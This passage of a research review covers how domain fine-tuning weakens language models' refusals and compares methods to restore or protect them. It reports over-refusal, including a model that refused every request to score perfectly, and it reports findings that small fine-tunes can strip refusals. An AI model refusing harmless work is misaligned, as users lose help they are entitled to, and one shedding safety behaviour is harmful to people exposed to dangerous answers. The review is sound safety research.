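| Merging | +1.3 | −1.9 | −4.1 |

The paper doesn't give domain scores for these methods, so we can't tell what they cost in medical, legal or financial skill.

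DPO had no effect because the model learned almost nothing from it. The loss stayed at about 0.693, its value when the model favours neither answer relative to the reference model. Paramkusham blames the small number of pairs, the single pass through the data and the low learning rate, which was a fortieth of the rate for domain training. Also, most of the pairs weren't chosen for safety.

The loss is also suspicious. If the reference was the original assistant, the domain-trained model should already have differed from it on many pairs, which would normally put the average loss somewhat above 0.693. The reference may have included the domain training. Whatever the cause, the DPO training failed in this run, so it provides little evidence about whether DPO can restore refusals.

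There is better evidence that DPO can bring refusals back. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models they had deliberately made unsafe. DPO on safety-specific pairs was generally the strongest repair, with some loss of general ability. Pairs from HH-RLHF worked less well.

Adding replay to medical training made Gemma much less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse by 45 percentage points. The results also varied widely by seed. In three financial runs that differed only in their seed, the model failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the requests.

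This is probably because most preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies and few are refusals. When Paramkusham applied the safety adapter to the original Gemma, which had no domain training, the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. The legal and financial replay runs also used over four times as much domain data as the ordinary runs. But the medical replay and ordinary runs used the same amount, and the largest increase was in the medical domain.

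Merging came closest to preserving refusals, raising the share of unrefused requests by 1.3 points, but it lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by 3.8 points. An earlier version of the merge, which combined the two adapters' component matrices separately, raised the share of unrefused requests by 9.1 points.

The study doesn't measure over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill a frozen computer program. A test with only harmful requests can't detect this. In one experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a Llama assistant fine-tuned on refusals got a perfect safety score by giving the same refusal to every request.

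### Why refusals don't return with instruction-following

IFEval tests instruction-following but not refusals, and the two skills come from different training data. Developers teach refusals with examples of harmful requests and suitable responses, and a general instruction set may contain few of these. It may even teach the model not to refuse, since almost every example shows it doing as it was asked. *Safety Offset Learning* attributes the loss of refusals to this shift from caution towards ordinary answering, whatever the instructions are about. A model that gets better at following instructions could therefore also follow harmful ones more readily, as Gemma's response to the safety adapter suggests.

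Published domain models often have this weakness. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for finance, medicine and law, found the lowest scores among models specialised in law and finance. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that the II-Medical models were less safe than the Qwen3 models they came from. The II-Medical models tested included II-Medical-8B, whose instruction-following the Kuaishou researchers had tried to repair. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) adds that medical fine-tuning may make harmful answers easier to act on.

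Refusals may nevertheless be fairly easy to restore. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, some complied with as many as 85.7% of the harmful requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The models' internal activations still contained the signal for refusing, but a signal for complying outweighed it near the output. A few safety examples restored the refusals.

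This suggests that a team could restore refusals with little data, provided the data contain refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the weight pattern behind refusals from the original model, which would avoid further training altogether.

### A test after continual pre-training

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on domain examples, but Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran the full sequence of CPT, SFT and preference training. They trained six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 base model with 1 billion parameters, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics, or safety material containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. All six then went through the same SFT, which included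 refusal examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs.

After SFT, the copies were within about a point of each other on IFEval, refusals and general ability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the copy trained on web text and by 24 in the one trained on safety text. The preference pairs rewarded helpful answers, and both copies lost refusals they had just learned in SFT. Karouzos and colleagues saw a similar drop when DPO followed SFT in OLMo 3.

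Reinforcement learning also reduced refusals, even though its reward was unrelated to safety. The team used GRPO to teach two of the copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell 17 points in the web-text copy and 6 points in the safety-text copy.

DPO lowered the refusal rate by an average of 21 points when the model was trained on safety text after web text, and by 36 points when the order was reversed. In CPT, domain text also normally comes after any safety material from the original pre-training. The team didn't test medical or legal text, but mathematics text gave no protection against the loss of refusals.

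The choice of text may matter less for large models. The advantage of safety text was 9 points when the 500 million tokens made up 1% of all training so far, but about half a point when they made up 0.0125%. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Since all the copies started from a base model, the experiment measures how well newly taught refusals survive DPO, not whether DPO can restore refusals that an assistant lost during CPT.

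### Protecting refusals during domain training

If ordinary preference data can remove refusals, a team may do better to protect them from the start. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to do this. They first trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or programming.

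One of the most effective methods, dark experience replay (DER), stores some of the safety examples along with the safe model's raw output scores for each token. During fine-tuning, the model has to keep reproducing those scores:

$$L_{\text{DER}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|f_\theta(x)-z\right\|^2\right]$$

Here z is the stored set of scores for a safety example x, f_θ(x) is the current model's set, and λ controls how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which the model complied after each kind of training, and its score in mathematics:

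| Method | After mathematics | After sentiment | After programming | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| Refresh learning (replay without stored scores) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Learning without forgetting (no safety data) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
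| Merging | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |

Replay worked very well for Alssum and colleagues, although it had made Gemma less safe in Paramkusham's study. The difference probably comes from the content of the replayed answers, since Alssum and colleagues replayed refusals and Paramkusham replayed mostly helpful answers. The stored output scores don't explain it, because refresh learning did just as well without them. The safety examples amounted to only 5% of the task data.

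DER increased over-refusal. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, it kept compliance with harmful requests below 6%, but the model refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with about 1% after ordinary SFT. Learning without forgetting, which keeps the network's internal activations close to the safe model's, held over-refusal to 3% or less. However, when harmful examples reached a fifth of the data, the model trained with this method complied with 56% of harmful requests.

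Companies may adapt one model to several fields in turn. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on medical, then legal, then programming examples. Their safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. With ordinary LoRA training, it fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the medical examples, 61.5 after the legal ones and 43.6 after the programming ones. With the paper's SafeAnchor method, it ended at 85.2, and the average score on the three domain tasks was 61.4, 1.3 points below that of ordinary training. After further training on finance and science, the safety score was 24.9 with ordinary training and 81.6 with SafeAnchor.

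SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safe answers. It then removes most or all of the part of each domain update that lies along them. For a single direction v of length 1 and an update g, full removal gives

$$\tilde g=g-(v\cdot g)\,v$$

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (2, 1), then v · g is 2 and the remaining update is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The method also penalises changed answers to the safety examples. After training on each field, it tests the model's refusals and runs a short round of replay if they have dropped too far. Removing the unsafe part of the updates accounted for most of the improvement, raising the final safety score to 82.4 on its own. Mixing 10% safety data into each field's training set raised it to only 64.8.

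The composite score makes the loss of refusals hard to judge because it averages three scores. It fell by 47.8 points, so the three scores fell by a total of 143 points, of which refusals can account for at most 100. Truthfulness and bias must therefore have worsened by a combined 43 points or more, whereas Paramkusham found that TruthfulQA fell by no more than 7 points after domain training. SafeAnchor's main tests also don't measure over-refusal.

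Both methods need safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead left out the training examples most likely to make the model less safe, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from a general instruction set, chosen by how strongly each would change the weights. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests. Compliance rose to 18.4% with the examples that would change the weights most, 12.7% with a random selection, and 5.8% with examples of medium effect.

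The most damaging examples tended to have very short answers where the assistant would have written long ones. They also moved the model back towards its base version, as document training did in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments. This might help explain why medical data, mostly exam questions with short answers, reduced refusals most in Gemma and Llama in Paramkusham's ordinary runs. But if a domain team leaves out such examples, the model could miss facts it needs to learn.

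### Training from a written policy

Hospitals, law firms and banks often have written rules before they have any examples of safe answers. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, turned such rules into training through a form of on-policy distillation:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The model to be trained answers each request with and without the policy in its prompt. Training keeps the requests where the policy changes the answer most.
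3. The student, which doesn't see the policy, writes new answers. A copy of the same model that does see the policy acts as the teacher.

The team first used a general safety policy and compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are percentages:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Suspicious but harmless requests answered | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
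| None, with the policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| SFT on safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| GRPO with a reward based on the policy | 7.5 | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

SFT, GRPO and PolicyAlign reduced harmful answers by similar amounts. SFT lowered scores on the general tests by almost six points. GRPO barely lowered them, but it increased over-refusal about as much as SFT did. The comparison didn't include DPO.

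With policies for specific fields, GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. PolicyAlign lowered the average from 3.9 to 2.1 in law, from 4.3 to 2.2 in finance and from 1.8 to 1.1 in medicine. SFT cost more domain skill:

| Test (%) | Original | SFT | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 58.9 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Questions about company finances | 42.0 | 35.3 | 42.0 |
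| Harmless financial requests answered | 99.9 | 85.6 | 99.3 |

The 13-point drop on the medical exam is the strongest evidence here. The drop in finance would amount to only ten questions if the team used the public 150-question set.

Wu and colleagues started from an ordinary assistant, so they tested adding safe behaviour, not restoring it after domain training. The method also relies on the teacher following a written policy. A domain model that has become bad at following instructions might teach its own safety rules poorly. If so, a team would have to repair its instruction-following first or use the original assistant as the teacher.
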